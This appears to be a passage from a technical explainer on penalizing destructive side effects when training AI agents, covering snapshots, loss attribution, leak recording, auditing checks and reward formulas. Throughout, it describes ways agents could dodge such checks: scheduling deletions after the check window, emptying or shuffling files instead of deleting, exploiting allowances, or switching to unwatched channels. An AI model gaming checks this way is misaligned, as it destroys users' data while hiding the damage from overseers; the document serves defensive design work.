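The designer has to decide how far to move the clock. Moving it 31 days would penalize an agent for using the 30-day quarantine folder, even if the owner would have looked for the file within a week. Stopping when the owner would need the file is better, but an agent could then avoid the penalty by scheduling a deletion for the following day. To catch this, the program can list the jobs that the agent created and run each one once, whatever its date, using a separate copy for each. This still misses a job that does harm only under conditions that the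 copy doesn't reproduce.

### Finding the step that caused the loss

Taking a snapshot after each command lets the designer trace damage to the script that caused it. If a cleanup script deletes 48,000 files, the journal entries for those deletions all fall between the snapshots taken before and after the script ran. The designer can then apply the deduction to the call that started the script, as Li and Shi did with destructive commands.

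The program can compare contents once at the end of the episode instead of after every call. If an item is missing, the program checks the snapshot from halfway through to see whether the loss came before or after it. Halving the remaining range each time finds the responsible call among 20 in at most five comparisons, provided the item never came back in between. For scheduled deletions, the program has to run the clock forward from each snapshot it checks, and the search then finds the call that scheduled the deletion.

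This method can still attribute a deletion to the wrong step. If a script keeps running in the background, its later deletions appear after the next command. The software can prevent this by waiting for background programs to finish before it takes a snapshot. A harder case is the earlier example of an agent that changes a script's target folder at step 5 and runs the script at step 9. To trace the loss back to step 5, the software would have to repeat step 9 with the original target folder and check whether the file survives.

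### Recording messages where they arrive

To check whether an agent sent information it shouldn't have, the program should examine what each recipient received. The designer gives every simulated person an inbox and routes email, calendar invitations and forwarded messages to it. A simulated web server records any information that arrives in a request. For shared documents, the program can open each document from the account of every person with access and search it for private text. The program then compares what people received with what the task allowed them to learn.

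*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a similar comparison for deployed agents. In its example, an agent marks an invoice as paid, and an automatic database rule also creates a notification that nobody approved. The agent's call returns success. The paper's system, EffectMatch, checks the database changes before they become permanent, finds one that is not on the approved list, and cancels both the invoice update and the notification. Because it counts copies, it would also catch a duplicate message. In tests on 12 business tasks, it rejected all 39 combinations of task and planted fault and allowed every correct run.

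EffectMatch returns a third verdict, "indeterminate", when it can't establish that it observed every change. A training program could discard such episodes, so that the agent gets no reward for using a channel the designer forgot to record. Zhang and colleagues also insist that the list of approved changes come from the application or the user, because an agent that wrote the list would be approving its own changes.

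### Testing with substitutes the designer left out

A check can catch the equivalent actions its designer anticipated and miss others. Abrich's method can reveal these gaps before training. A tester adds one harmful change to a correct solution and runs the check on the result. A separate program confirms that the harm occurred, so the tester doesn't mistake harm that the check missed for a harmless change.

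Someone who hasn't seen the check should write some of these changes, and the designer should not use those changes to improve the check. If the check catches all of 30 such changes, it probably misses fewer than 10% of changes of that kind, assuming the 30 are independent and a fair sample. Small variations on one idea are not independent. In Abrich's audit, variants of the same task and edit received the same verdict in 107 of 109 groups, so testing thirty ways of emptying a file would provide little more evidence than testing one.

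The test set should also contain harmless changes, such as compressing a file, moving it to a folder the owner can open, or correcting a few words. These show how often the check penalizes good work.

### What the check costs

False penalties are the most serious drawback. An agent that loses points for ordinary edits may stop editing, which leads back to the inaction trap. The allowances prevent many of these penalties, but someone has to write them for every task, and they create new gaps. With an allowance of 0.1, an agent can remove a tenth of every file without penalty, including the one line that mattered. Counting missing lines is also a crude measure of loss, because an agent could shuffle a contract's lines into nonsense without removing any.

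A language model's judgment is not yet a good replacement for the allowances. Abrich cites a test in which judges reviewed recordings of agents at work. The judge that was best at detecting harmful side effects correctly identified the type of mistake in only 24.1% of 232 such runs.

Checking also slows training. On Zhong and colleagues' test machine, reading a gigabyte from disk takes about two seconds. If the protected files total a gigabyte, comparing them at the end of each of Tu and Tu's 12,000 episodes would add almost seven hours of reading. Comparing them after every call, up to 240,000 times, could add more than five days. Running the checks on parallel machines shortens the wait without reducing the total work. A journal saves much more, because the program reads only the files that changed. YoloFS itself barely slowed file reads and writes.

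A designer who skips the snapshots saves effort but has to subtract the penalty from the reward for the whole episode. This can slow learning, as it did in Li and Shi's file-handling tasks.

### When to keep a name-based penalty

A state comparison can't detect a risky action that happened to do no harm. Suppose the agent deletes a folder without looking inside, and the folder turns out to be empty. Nothing is lost, so the agent pays nothing, but the same habit could destroy someone's work after release. Nor can the comparison detect a missing confirmation, as when a τ-bench agent issues the right return without asking the customer. A rule that depends on the action and what came before it can penalize both. The designer can add it as a second deduction:

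R = R_task − λ · L − μ · 1[flagged action without the required check]

L is the total loss found by the state comparison, and μ is the extra deduction. In the disk-quota example with λ = 5 and μ = 1, if the agent never makes the required check before calling delete, deleting is worth 3.9, while emptying is still worth 4.8 and asking 6.4. Under the choice rule used earlier, the agent asks in about 78% of episodes, up from 70% without the extra deduction. It still prefers emptying to deleting, but the penalty for lost content applies to both.

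The combination goes wrong if the named action is safer than its substitutes, as with a delete tool that moves files to a recycle bin. A correct state comparison deducts nothing while the owner can still restore the file, but μ would push the agent toward overwriting files instead if the comparison failed to detect the loss from overwriting. The designer should leave such a tool off the list, and should waive the deduction when the user has asked for the deletion.

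Some actions need to be blocked rather than penalized, which is why YoloFS asks the user before a program opens a sensitive file. Similarly, a training container should have no route to real mailboxes, because a penalty after the episode would not undo an email that reached a real person.

Even if the designer drops the name-based penalty from the reward, the training log should still count delete calls. If the number of calls falls while the state comparison shows as much lost content as before, the agent has switched to another way of destroying files.
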